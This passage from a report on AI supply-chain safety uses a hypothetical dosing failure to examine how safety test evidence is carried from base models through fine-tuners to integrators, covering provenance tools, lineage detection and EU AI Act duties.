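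1. The supplier assumes what safety requirements the part will have to meet and what its surroundings will be like.
2. The supplier develops and tests the part to a stated level of rigour, and assembles the evidence that it meets the assumed requirements.
3. The supplier lists the requirements and the *assumptions of use* in a safety manual.
4. The integrator checks that the assumed requirements match those of its own vehicle and that the vehicle satisfies every assumption of use.
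5. If something doesn't match, the integrator adds further safety measures or chooses another part.

The supplier's evidence applies only if the actual conditions of use match those the supplier assumed. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, for example, requires the system integrator to verify and fulfil all the assumptions of use.

In *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements*, Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues treat each such arrangement as a contract in the engineering sense, which states how the part will behave if certain assumptions hold. Some contracts must hold in every setting where the part is used, and others apply only in particular settings. Engineers attach the supporting test results and test conditions to each contract. Anyone who modifies the part must reassess all its contracts.

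The base developer could have written its dosing result in this form, guaranteeing a failure rate below 0.6 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, on questions about adult doses of common tablets. The guarantee would hold only on the assumptions that the questions are in English, the system prompt is the tested one and nobody has trained the model further. The integrator would have had to check the last assumption and would have found it false. It could then have asked the fine-tuner for a new test, run one itself, or added a separate check on every dose.

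### How far this works for models

The car industry's method suits an integrator that uses a model unchanged and adds its own software. It suits fine-tuning less well, because the method covers parts that ZVEI says customers can reuse without modification. Once a company fine-tunes a model, the original guarantee lapses, and the company has to act as a new supplier with its own assumptions and evidence.

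The kind of guarantee also has to change. ZVEI's advice treats a software fault as either violating a safety requirement or not, without assigning it a probability. But a language model may answer the same dosing question correctly 199 times and wrongly once. According to *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), conventional functional safety standards have dealt poorly with machine learning. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes contracts with probabilistic guarantees for each kind of situation, which engineers update as they collect data from use.

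ISO (2024) has since published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, and already lists it for revision. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies it to a system that recognises stop signs. One requirement is that the system correctly detects a sign in 95 per cent of the frames taken within 80 metres of it. If the system meets a requirement only for some inputs, its developers must report this to those responsible for the rest of the vehicle. They must also assess how the target hardware and software differ from those used in development. Model suppliers could adopt both rules. A base developer would then have to disclose that its dosing test left out children, and an integrator would have to consider whether a compressed copy still behaved like the original.

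It is much harder to list the assumptions for a language model. Engineers can list most of what matters for recognising a stop sign, such as its distance, lighting and angle. But people can ask a language model almost anything, in any wording, so its supplier may not know which conditions affect the answers. For example, nobody would have thought to list an assumption about the user's name. The integrator can therefore use the assumptions of use to catch known mismatches, such as further training or a different language, but still has to test the finished application.

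### The cost of testing again

A rule that every change invalidates every test would be expensive. Williams and colleagues warn that direct regulation of downstream developers could be impractical and could stifle innovation, because these developers are so numerous and varied. Frequent updates make the problem worse. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), based on interviews with people in the field, found that one-off certification was incompatible with frequent releases. A company may leave a known fault in place if a small correction means paying for a full set of tests.

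One answer is to repeat only the tests that a change could affect. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Bate, 2014) proposes labelling each piece of evidence with its version and a list of the inputs behind it. If a component's durability test feeds into a failure analysis, and that analysis feeds into another, software can flag both analyses when the component changes. The digests in a signed dosing test could serve the same purpose. Repeating only the affected tests saves a lot of work when an integrator replaces a display template, but much less after fine-tuning, because every test of the model's behaviour depends on the weights.

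The cost also varies greatly between tests. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) distinguishes between cases where new evidence requires something like a physical test site and cases where engineers can cheaply check a property from scratch. The dosing test is fairly cheap apart from the pharmacists' marking. An expert assessment of whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack may cost more than a small fine-tuner can afford.

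A smaller test can also catch a large deterioration. A model that fails 2.4 per cent of dosing prompts has a 95 per cent chance of failing at least one of 124 chosen at random. A fine-tuner could run that many after every training run and keep the full 500 for versions it intends to release. A single failure would be enough to show that the base developer's result might no longer hold. A clean result on 124 prompts would support an upper limit of about 2.4 per cent, which is too high to replace the base developer's 0.6 per cent.

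According to the certification interviews, vendors and evaluators negotiated how much old evidence to reuse based on the size of the change and the time since the last evaluation. For minor changes, they reused as much as they could. Fine-tuners and integrators could reach similar agreements, but they would need a better way to judge whether a change is minor than the amount of extra training. A short retest would provide one by measuring how much the model's answers have changed.

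## Tracing a harmful output back to the tests relied on

Suppose the pharmacy chain hires an investigator after the overdose. The investigator can learn from signed records which model recommended the dose and which tests covered it. The investigator also has to rerun the dosing prompts to find out where in the supply chain the problem arose.

### From the log to the tests

The investigator starts from the recommendation and works upstream:

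1. Find the recommendation in the deployment log. A good entry gives the digest of the model that answered (7be1...), the digest of the system prompt, the filters, databases and sampling settings in use, and the exact text that the model received.
2. Look up the bill of materials for that digest, which lists the base model (c04d...) as the ancestor. Repeat this for each ancestor until reaching a model that has none. Here that takes one step.
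3. For the application and for each model, collect the signed tests whose subject has the matching digest, and check the signatures.
4. Compare the conditions of each test with the log entry, and mark the test as valid, outdated or missing for the configuration in use.

A test is valid if it covered the exact model and settings in the log and had not expired on the day of the overdose. A test is outdated if its result is genuine but something the test depended on has since changed.

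| Test | Record found | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the fine-tuned model | The fine-tuner's test, subject 7be1... | Valid, if the settings match |
| Dosing safety of the base model | The base developer's test, subject c04d... | Outdated, because of the further training |
| Dosing safety of the fine-tuned model | None | Missing |
| Dosing safety of the whole application | None | Missing |

Before looking for records, the investigator should list the tests that the application needed. Someone who only collects existing records would find two genuine, signed tests and might not notice that two others are missing.

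Since developers don't record every test they run, the investigator should also ask the fine-tuner and the integrator directly.

The dates matter as well. If the fine-tuner signed a dosing test the week after the overdose, the integrator can't have relied on it. Even an earlier test may have played no part in the integrator's decision. A verification summary from the integrator's own release that lists the test among its inputs would be better evidence of reliance.

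The procedure depends heavily on the log. If the pharmacy chain recorded only "version 2.0", the integrator may be able to supply the digests from its release records. If the application called a hosted model, the log can hold only a version name, which the investigator has to trust without being able to check it.

### Searching the records with GUAC

One person can follow these steps by hand for one application and two models, but a company with hundreds of applications would need a database. GUAC (Graph for Understanding Artifact Composition) is a free tool that Kusari, a security company, started with Google and Purdue University. *GUAC 1.0 is Now Available* (Patel, Lum and Torres-Arias, 2025) explains that GUAC collects bills of materials, loads them into a graph database and adds information such as known vulnerabilities and licences. A graph database stores items and the links between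 them, so a query can follow a chain of links.

For the pharmacy example, the query would start at the artifact with the digest 7be1..., follow the links to what its maker built it from, and list the claims attached to each artifact along the way. The September 2024 version of GUAC's data model, as listed in pkg.go.dev's *model* (2024), has most of the necessary parts. It identifies an artifact by its digest and hash function, and a SLSA provenance record links the artifact to its builder and materials. If the fine-tuner had published provenance that listed the base model as a material, the query would reach c04d... in one step.

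GUAC's design notes separate facts from claims. Even a package's stated digest counts as a claim, because a bill of materials can be wrong. Each claim keeps a reference to the document it came from, so an investigator who finds two different base models listed for one fine-tuned model can check both documents. The notes also distinguish between trusting the identity of whoever made a claim and trusting that party as an authority on the subject. The plan for the first version covered only identity, so an investigator would still have to decide whether the fine-tuner was competent to judge dosing answers.

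That data model had no type for a safety test. Users could certify an artifact as "good" or "bad" with a written justification, or attach general metadata. A justification could mention the 500 prompts, but software couldn't easily compare it with the system prompt in a log. The integrator would probably have to write its own importer for dosing tests and a query for marking them. Patel and colleagues say GUAC is designed for such extensions.

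Lieberman and Lum, who work on GUAC, say it can also help find applications that lack a bill of materials or SLSA attestations. A similar query could find every application that gives dosing advice without a current dosing test.

### Finding every product that depends on a model

If the base developer discovers that its scoring guide was wrong and withdraws the dosing test, companies need to run the query in reverse, from the model to everything built on it.

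GUAC has a command for this, which it calls a patch plan. GUAC's *Query for a patch plan via CLI Demo* starts from antlr, a library that analyses text, and groups everything that depends on it into levels:

| Level | What the query found |
|---|---|
| 0 | The antlr library |
| 1 | cel-go, a library that uses antlr |
| 2 | Caddy, a web server, and a component of Kubernetes, which manages applications across many machines |
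| 3 | The packaged version of Caddy that people install |

A company that can't repair the library can look for a repair at the next level. The command also lists any contacts in the database, though there were none in the demonstration. If the search started from the base model, the fine-tuned model would appear at level 1 and the pharmacy application at level 2.

The query covers only documents that somebody has loaded. The integrator can trace its own products, but the base developer usually doesn't know who downloaded its weights, so it can't list the affected applications. Nguyen and colleagues used public metadata and code searches to identify some of the applications that use flagged models. They found 657 of the models in 1,239 applications hosted on Hugging Face. Of the 419 models fine-tuned from flagged ones, only 43 were flagged themselves.

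### VEX statements

A list of dependent products doesn't show which of them are affected by a flaw. Suppose someone finds a security flaw in the part of numparse that reads dates. The integrator's application uses numparse only for doses, so any customer who searches the application's bill of materials for numparse would get a false alarm.

Suppliers can prevent this with a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) statement, which records whether a known flaw affects a particular product. *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, requires each statement to name one vulnerability, at least one product and one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. An "affected" statement must include a recommended action, and a "not affected" statement must include a reason. The integrator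 could state that numparse is affected but the application is not, because the application never runs the faulty code.

Customers have trouble checking VEX statements. One participant in the interviews for *An Empirical Study on Software Bill of Materials* (2023) said that "the only way to prove it wrong is to make an exploit yourself". CISA's *When to Issue a VEX* (2023) treats issuing a statement as a business decision for most suppliers, so they can also choose not to issue one. Third parties may write VEX statements too.

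Existing VEX statements deal with security flaws. Even *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026), which builds VEX into a bill of materials for AI, applies it to entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In *Building Trust* (2024), Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues at Red Hat, a software company, propose a counterpart for safety hazards called Hazards Exposure eXchange. They argue that safety hazards need their own procedures, partly because views of what is harmful change over time, whereas a security flaw exists from the moment someone writes the code.

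For the failed dosing test, such a statement might look like this:

```
failure:         dosing prompts, version 1, sha256 e82a...
                 scoring guide, sha256 b46f...
found in:        the fine-tuned model, sha256 7be1...
result:          12 failures in 500
product:         the application, version 2.0
status:          affected
action:          switch off dosing advice until a retest passes
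derived models:  under investigation until tested
```

Failed safety tests don't have catalogue numbers the way software vulnerabilities do, so the statement identifies the failure by the prompts and the scoring guide. It also needs a measured failure rate, because the model's answers vary between runs. The last line covers fine-tuned versions because VEX assumes no status for a product that isn't mentioned, and a reader could take the omission to mean that those versions are unaffected.

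The permitted reasons for "not affected" would have to change too:

| Reason in VEX | Equivalent for the dosing failures |
|---|---|
| The component is not in the product | The product doesn't use the fine-tuned model |
| The faulty code is not in the component | None. A retest can show that a failure is rare, but not that the model can no longer make it |
| The product never runs the faulty code | The application never sends dosing questions to the model |
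| An attacker can't control the faulty code | Irrelevant, since an ordinary question can produce an overdose |
| The product has built-in protection | A separate check blocks every dose above the maximum |

Under VEX, built-in protection counts only if it completely prevents exploitation by known methods and users can't turn it off. A dose check that stopped 11 of the 12 overdoses wouldn't qualify, although it would greatly reduce the danger. *SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* includes a status called "Affected: Mitigated", which would suit this case if the supplier also gave the remaining failure rate.

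Customers could check a safety statement more easily than an ordinary VEX statement. A pharmacy chain with access to the prompts, the scoring guide and the application can rerun the test without inventing an attack.

### Rerunning the prompts on each model

According to the records, nobody tested the fine-tuned model for dosing safety, but an untested model can still be safe. To find out whether fine-tuning affected dosing safety, the investigator runs the 500 prompts on every model in the lineage, with the same system prompt, sampling settings and scoring guide. The pharmacists who score the answers shouldn't know which model produced them.

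The base model fails none of the prompts and the fine-tuned model fails 12, or 2.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.4 to 4.1 per cent. Both models answered the same prompts, so the investigator can compare them prompt by prompt. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each of the 12 prompts that only one model failed would have been equally likely to be failed by either model. The chance that the same model would fail all 12 is then 2 × (1/2)^12, or about 1 in 2,000, which is strong evidence that the fine-tuning step caused the failures.

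The calculation treats the 12 failures as independent events. If they all concern the same medicine, the evidence is much weaker, so the investigator should read the 12 answers as well as count them. Running each of the 12 prompts perhaps 20 times on both models also helps. If the fine-tuned model fails a prompt nearly every time, that suggests a consistent error, but if it fails only once in 20 runs, the original failure may have been due to chance.

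This comparison requires saved copies of the models. The base model's weights are public, but the fine-tuner might have deleted version 1 after replacing it. If the fine-tuner trained in several stages and saved a copy after each, the investigator can run the prompts on every copy and narrow the problem down to one stage.

The rerun doesn't prove that the fine-tuned model's tendency to fail caused this patient's overdose. The application's database might have supplied the wrong weight for the patient, in which case the base model could have made the same recommendation. The investigator can check this by running the exact input from the log many times on both models, then adding back the integrator's system prompt, filters and databases one at a time.

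It also doesn't show how much the base model contributed. Suppose the base model knew little about doses but usually replied "ask a pharmacist" when a question was risky, and the pharmacists marked those replies as passes. Training for accuracy might then have taught the model always to give a number, exposing a weakness the base model already had. The investigator should therefore count how many of the base model's 500 passes were correct doses and how many were refusals.

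Two further experiments could help show whether the dosing failures came from a fragile base model, harmful fine-tuning data, or both. The investigator could fine-tune the base model on unrelated, harmless data, and fine-tune a different base model on the fine-tuner's data. If the failures appear only in the first experiment, the base model was probably fragile. If they appear only in the second, the data is the likelier cause. If they appear in both, both may have contributed. Each experiment needs several runs, since Fraser and colleagues found that the random seed alone can noticeably change a model's safety. The runs should need little computing, because the original fine-tuning was so small. However, the second experiment requires the fine-tuner's private data, which the fine-tuner might refuse to hand over without a court order.

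### A product launched without naming its base model

All of this assumes the investigator knows which base model the fine-tuner used. In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had not disclosed that its new coding model, Composer 2, was built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor, which then confirmed the connection. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who had examined the model.

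Cursor had a licence through a company called Fireworks, so the complaint was about disclosure. Lee Robinson of Cursor said the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model, and that the final model's benchmark results therefore differed from Kimi K2.5's. If so, Kimi's safety results might not have applied to Composer 2 either. But a customer who knew which base model Cursor had used could have looked up its weaknesses and checked whether Composer 2 shared them. *Model Drop* (2026), from the newsletter Handy AI, reports that Composer 2.5, released in May, started from the same version of Kimi K2.5.

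### Testing for an undisclosed base with the weights

Investigators can use statistical tests to look for an undisclosed base model. The most precise tests compare weights. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, and their order is arbitrary because shuffling them, along with their connections, doesn't change the model's answers. Training starts from random weights, so there is no reason to expect unit 7 in one model to resemble unit 7 in an independently trained model. Fine-tuning, however, normally leaves every unit in its place.

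*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to test whether two models were trained from separate random starting weights. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other. The pairing is random if the models are independent, but if one descends from the other, units usually pair with those in the same position, such as unit 7 with unit 7. The test gives an exact *p*-value, which is the chance that independent models would produce a pairing at least this orderly.

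A fine-tuner can defeat this version by shuffling the units after training. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test that pairs the units twice and checks whether the pairings agree. Each pairing uses a different set of internal values, and a shuffle should have to move both sets together. The test gives no exact *p*-value, but its results for 141 independent pairs of models were distributed much as true *p*-values would be. It still detected the relationship after the researchers retrained individual layers from scratch.

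Other researchers have focused on making these tests easier to run. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool that reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model whose full download is about 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with a library of known base models. It takes about two minutes and gives no firm answer when the evidence is ambiguous. It can also estimate the recipe of a merged model. In one case, its estimates of each parent's contribution were within 0.011 of the published proportions.

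### Testing through an API

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the answers of a model and its suspected parent. The test sends both models the same random prompts, chosen so that the next word is hard to guess, and counts how often the first token of their answers matches. It then repeats the comparison with unrelated *control models* in place of the suspected parent. It reports a family relationship only if the suspected parent matches significantly more often than every control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

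They tried the test on more than 600 models and measured its *precision*, the share of reported relationships that are real, and its *recall*, the share of real relationships that it reports.

| Test | Needs | Accuracy | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact version | Weights of two models with the same design | Found all 69 related pairs among 210 | Shuffling the units, distillation |
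| Zhu and colleagues, second version | Weights, designs may differ | Detected every related pair tested | Distillation |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of the weights | Found 13 of 13 parents, with no false match in 107 unrelated pairs | Distillation, possibly deliberate disguise |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers to 3,000 prompts | Precision 90–95%, recall 80–90% | Heavy retraining, deliberate disguise, poor choice of controls |

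In distillation, a developer trains a new model to imitate another's outputs without copying its weights. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) found that distillation made a student model agree more often with its teacher but left its lineage score at about 0.002, compared with at least 0.855 for fine-tuned and pruned models. A distilled model might still pick up its teacher's dosing mistakes, so a negative lineage result doesn't rule out an inherited problem.

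The absence of false matches in the 107 unrelated pairs is encouraging, but by the same arithmetic as for the dosing test, it is consistent with a false-match rate of up to about 2.8 per cent. The rate could be higher because the pairs share models and are not fully independent.

The precision of the API test depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55 per cent on one set of models and below 10 per cent on the other. Two independent medical models may give similar answers because they cover the same subject, so an investigator in the pharmacy case should use other medical models as controls. Sending more prompts raises recall but lowers precision, because the test starts to pick up slight similarities between unrelated models. The test is more precise when an investigator already suspects a particular base. Precision was close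 to 100 per cent when the researchers named the parent in advance.

A match also doesn't show which model came first, or whether both descend from a third. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) tries to distinguish models that share a base from those that only belong to the same series. For models with several parents, *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) produces a list of likely sources that should include all the true ones at a chosen confidence level.

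A similarity score means little without scores for unrelated models. Bin Adil and Aamir recount a dispute from July 2025, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between internal measurements of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. People argued about the number for days until someone compared it with unrelated pairs, which scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied that its model came from Qwen, and no neutral party could rerun the analysis.

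Composer 2 would have been a hard case for any of these tests. Cursor sells access to the model without publishing its weights, so outsiders would have had to rely on the model's answers. According to Robinson, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computation as the base model's training. The most heavily retrained model that Zhu and colleagues report had received additional training equal to only 37.5 per cent of its base model's, and they had access to the weights.

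## What the EU AI Act makes suppliers hand over

An integrator that finds a gap in its safety records can ask its suppliers for the missing information, but they may refuse. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires some suppliers to answer. The EU amended the relevant rules in July 2026, and several don't apply yet. The Act regulates the safety of AI products, and other laws cover compensation for injured people.

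### Who counts as a provider

Most duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops an AI system or model (or has one developed) and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The Act treats models separately from systems, which are what people use, such as an application with a language model inside it. The model and the system can have different providers.

The strictest rules cover *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as ranking job applicants, or because it falls under EU product law that requires an outside assessment. Software that recommends doses would probably count as a medical device that needs such an assessment, which would make the integrator in the pharmacy example the provider of a high-risk system.

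A later company can also become the provider. The European Commission's *Article 25*, an up-to-date copy of the provision, lists three ways this can happen:

- The company puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

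The pharmacy chain would become the provider if it bought a general office assistant and set it up to recommend doses, even if it made no technical changes. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives a similar example of a company that uses a licensed chat system to build a tool for ranking CVs. It is less clear whether the company would become a provider if its staff ranked the candidates themselves and only asked a general assistant to summarise the CVs. Under a strict reading, many ordinary users would become providers of high-risk systems.

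Whether a modification is substantial depends partly on which changes the original provider had planned at the time of the system's assessment. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and others, from different vendors, use its score to advise on anaesthetics and set alarm thresholds. The first vendor retrains its system on newer patients, under a plan it declared in advance. The retraining probably isn't a substantial modification, so nobody becomes a new provider. But the other systems now receive scores unlike those their makers tested them on, so their old test results may no longer apply.

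### What the first provider must share

When a new provider takes over, the first one stops being the provider of that particular system but has to help its successor. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), spells out what this help includes under Article 25(2):

- technical documentation sufficient to assess whether the system complies
- known limitations and failure modes
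- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

A first provider that had seen its system recommend overdoses would therefore have to disclose this. It wouldn't have to look for failures it didn't know about, but the new provider could use the technical access to run its own tests.

The first provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and a cautious supplier has good reason to include one. Where the duty does apply, trade secrets must still be protected.

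Article 25(2) probably wouldn't help the integrator in the pharmacy example. It binds a company that first put an AI *system* on the market, but the base developer and the fine-tuner supplied models. The integrator would have to rely on Article 25(4).

### The written agreement with suppliers

Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies part of it must agree in writing what information, technical access and other assistance the supplier will give. The assistance must be enough for the provider to comply with the Act.

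The amendment made this duty stricter. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that parliamentary negotiators wanted to extend cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models and penalise breaches. The final law adds "AI model" to the list of what a third party might supply. It also allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaches of Article 25(2) and (4).

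The fines may not apply to every supplier. They cover "providers and operators", and the Act's definition of an operator includes deployers, importers and distributors but not companies that only supply a component. So the fine-tuner could arguably have a duty to make an agreement but face no fine under this provision for not making one.

The law refers to the "generally acknowledged state of the art" but doesn't otherwise specify what the agreement must contain. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may publish model terms, but companies don't have to use them. The law firm DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to cover topics including testing, failure modes, model updates and audit rights. The integrator would have benefited most from a clause requiring the fine-tuner to list the safety tests it ran on the delivered file,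 identified by its digest, and any earlier tests it had not repeated. Without that clause, the fine-tuner could hand over complete accuracy results without mentioning doses.

In *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) sees some advantage in this vagueness, because companies can adapt the agreement to their circumstances. But suppliers that find the duty uncertain or excessive might stop serving high-risk customers, including in medicine. Schnurr gives no figures for how many might withdraw. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft.

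A more immediate problem is that the two sides may have no contract. A company that uses a model through a cloud service has a contract with the cloud company, but perhaps not with the model's developer. Schnurr adds that the provider of a web service called by an AI agent may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system. In the pharmacy example, the integrator deals with the fine-tuner, and the base developer may never have heard of either company.

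Article 25(4) exempts people who publish tools, services, processes or components under a free and open-source licence, so the volunteer who maintains numparse owes the integrator nothing. However, the exemption excludes general-purpose AI models, so the base developer apparently needs a written agreement even though it gives its weights away. The article doesn't specify how a developer could make that agreement with thousands of strangers who download the weights. Standard terms published with the weights might be a practical solution, if regulators accept them.

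### When the duties apply

Article 25 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation for general-purpose models (Article 53) | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| Commission's power to fine providers of those models | 2 August 2026 |
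| Article 25, for systems that are high-risk because of their use | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 25, for systems that are high-risk under product law | 2 August 2028 |

If the pharmacy's application is a medical device, the 2028 date applies. A high-risk system that is on the market by the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption covers every copy of the same type and model, so the integrator could sell one copy in July 2028 and go on selling identical copies for years. Replacing the language model would presumably count as a significant change, which gives the integrator a reason to keep an old model even when a safer one is available. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

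The Commission could also narrow these duties before they take effect. By 2 August 2027, it must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection. It may then limit several parts of the AI Act, including Article 25, for those products, which include medical devices.

### Where test results go

Separate rules already apply to *general-purpose* models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10^23 operations to train, unless its abilities are unusually narrow. The base model in the pharmacy example, at 3×10^24, would qualify. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses *systemic risk*, meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, and adds further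 duties.

The provider of a general-purpose model must keep two sets of documents. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out their purposes, and a Commission Q&A summarises their contents.

| | For companies building on the model | For the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI |
| Delivery | The provider must make it available | On request |
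| Main contents | Intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, integration instructions, type and origin of the data | Design, training and testing process, data, computing power, energy use |
| Limitations | Enough for "a good understanding" of them | No separate heading in the summary |
| Test results | Not listed | "The results of its evaluation" |

The Act therefore expressly requires test results only in the documentation for the AI Office. Even there, Annex XI requires a detailed account of evaluation methods and results only for models that pose systemic risk.

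Some safety findings should still reach downstream companies, because they need to understand the model's limitations and meet their own obligations. If a model had failed 12 of 500 dosing prompts, for example, its provider could hardly claim that customers understood its limitations without knowing about the failures. But the provider could satisfy the rule by writing that the model "may give unsafe doses", without disclosing the prompts, settings or failure rate. If nobody had tested the model for dosing safety, there would be no result to disclose.

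The AI Office must keep what it receives confidential, so the integrator can't get the missing details from it. The pharmacy chain is in a slightly better position because, once the high-risk rules apply, Article 13 will require the integrator to give the chain instructions that include the accuracy found in testing and any known risks to health.

### The open-source exemption

The base developer in the pharmacy example probably doesn't have to prepare either set of documents. Article 53 exempts models released under a free and open-source licence if the weights, the design and information on how to use the model are public. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, and exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

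The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. According to the European Commission, a ban on commercial use or a limit on the number of users would disqualify it. A proportionate restriction on uses that endanger public safety would not disqualify it, so the base developer might be able to forbid dosing advice and keep its exemption.

Selling access to a hosted copy probably doesn't end the exemption either. Under the guidelines, a developer can offer optional paid services alongside a free model and keep the exemption, but not if its paid service is the only way to access the model.

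The exemption doesn't remove all disclosure, because the public information on using the model must at least describe its capabilities and limitations. But the base developer published the dosing test by choice. Oddly, Article 53 excuses the developer from preparing documents for downstream companies because its model is open, while Article 25(4) will require it to agree in writing with any of them that builds a high-risk system on what help it will provide.

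### The one-third threshold

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't specify who is responsible for compliance when someone fine-tunes a model that already has a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, the fine-tuner becomes the provider of the modified model only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines treat the use of more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

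For the pharmacy's base model, the threshold is one third of 3×10^24, or 10^24 operations. The fine-tuner used 10^20, one ten-thousandth of that, so it would not become the provider of a general-purpose model. It could still become the provider of a high-risk system if it built its model into a dosing application and sold the application under its own name.

The guidelines include a formula for estimating how much training this involves. For many language models, the number of operations is roughly 6 × *P* × *D*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 3×10^24 operations. Fine-tuning it with 10^20 operations would use about 330 million tokens, while reaching the threshold would take 3.3 trillion.

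A fine-tuner that doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead. For a model without systemic risk, this is one third of 10^23 operations, which is still more than 300 times what the fine-tuner used.

The European Commission chose to measure computation because companies can estimate it fairly easily and it reflects both the size of the model and the amount of data. A relative threshold also treats small and large models alike, since training a larger model on the same data takes more computation. The Commission expects that a modification that reaches the threshold will change the model enough to matter to regulators and customers, and will involve enough new data to raise copyright questions. It accepts that computation is an imperfect measure of capability and that few modifications currently reach the threshold, and it may revise the rule.

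By Cursor's account of its training, Composer 2 would be one of the few, at about nine times the threshold.

The threshold is a poor guide to safety, since far smaller amounts of fine-tuning on harmless data have made models less safe. It is also an unreliable guide to capability, because changes that take little compute can improve a finished model considerably.

The law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the one-third threshold as a rule of thumb and a significant change as the core test. A regulator could therefore treat a smaller modification as significant. But 12 failures in 500 dosing prompts might not meet the core test. The model is still about as general and capable as before, and an error in one pharmacy application is not obviously a systemic risk. The Commission's questions and answers also suggest that it will apply the threshold fairly firmly.

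Lowering the threshold would have limited benefit, because a fine-tuner that crosses it has to document only its own changes and new data. Unless the model poses systemic risk, the rules for general-purpose models don't require a new safety test. The Act leaves testing mainly to the provider of the high-risk system, which must test the system before putting it on the market. The threshold is a reasonable way to spare thousands of small companies paperwork, as long as nobody assumes that a model needs no new testing just because its fine-tuner doesn't count as a new provider.

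### The Code of Practice on similar models

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025, contains the Act's closest thing to a rule on reusing safety evidence. Its safety chapter is for developers of models with systemic risk. They may skip some steps, such as independent external evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model whose risks they already consider acceptable.

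The developer has to compare the two models separately for each risk. It must not foresee the new model causing harm in any materially different way, and the new model must score at most negligibly higher on quick tests of the relevant dangerous abilities. The developer must also know of no change to the model's design, behaviour or safeguards that is likely to materially increase the risk. It needs enough information about the reference model to make these judgements.

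This approach is better than counting operations because it requires evidence about the new model. However, a test of dangerous abilities can miss a model that has become less cautious but no more capable, and developers often don't foresee that fine-tuning will have this effect. The rule also wouldn't apply to the pharmacy's base model, which is below the systemic-risk threshold, and the chapter is mainly about large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. A fine-tuner could still use the method by running a short dosing test on both models before relying on the older result.

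### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order the provider to reduce a risk or recall the model, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office, for example if a provider without an exemption refuses to supply the required documents.

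Developers that follow the Code of Practice can expect the AI Office to focus on whether they keep to it, and the Commission may take adherence to the Code into account when it sets a fine. Other developers have to show by other means how they comply, and may receive more requests for information. Signing the Code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, because only an official European standard can do that.

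The guidelines, including the one-third threshold, describe how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, but they don't bind the courts. The EU's Court of Justice could interpret the rules differently.

A serious overdose could involve two regulators, because the AI Office supervises general-purpose models while national authorities would supervise the pharmacy's application. A national authority that needs information about the base model can ask the AI Office to request it from the developer. But if the open-source exemption applies, the developer may never have had to write down its test results.

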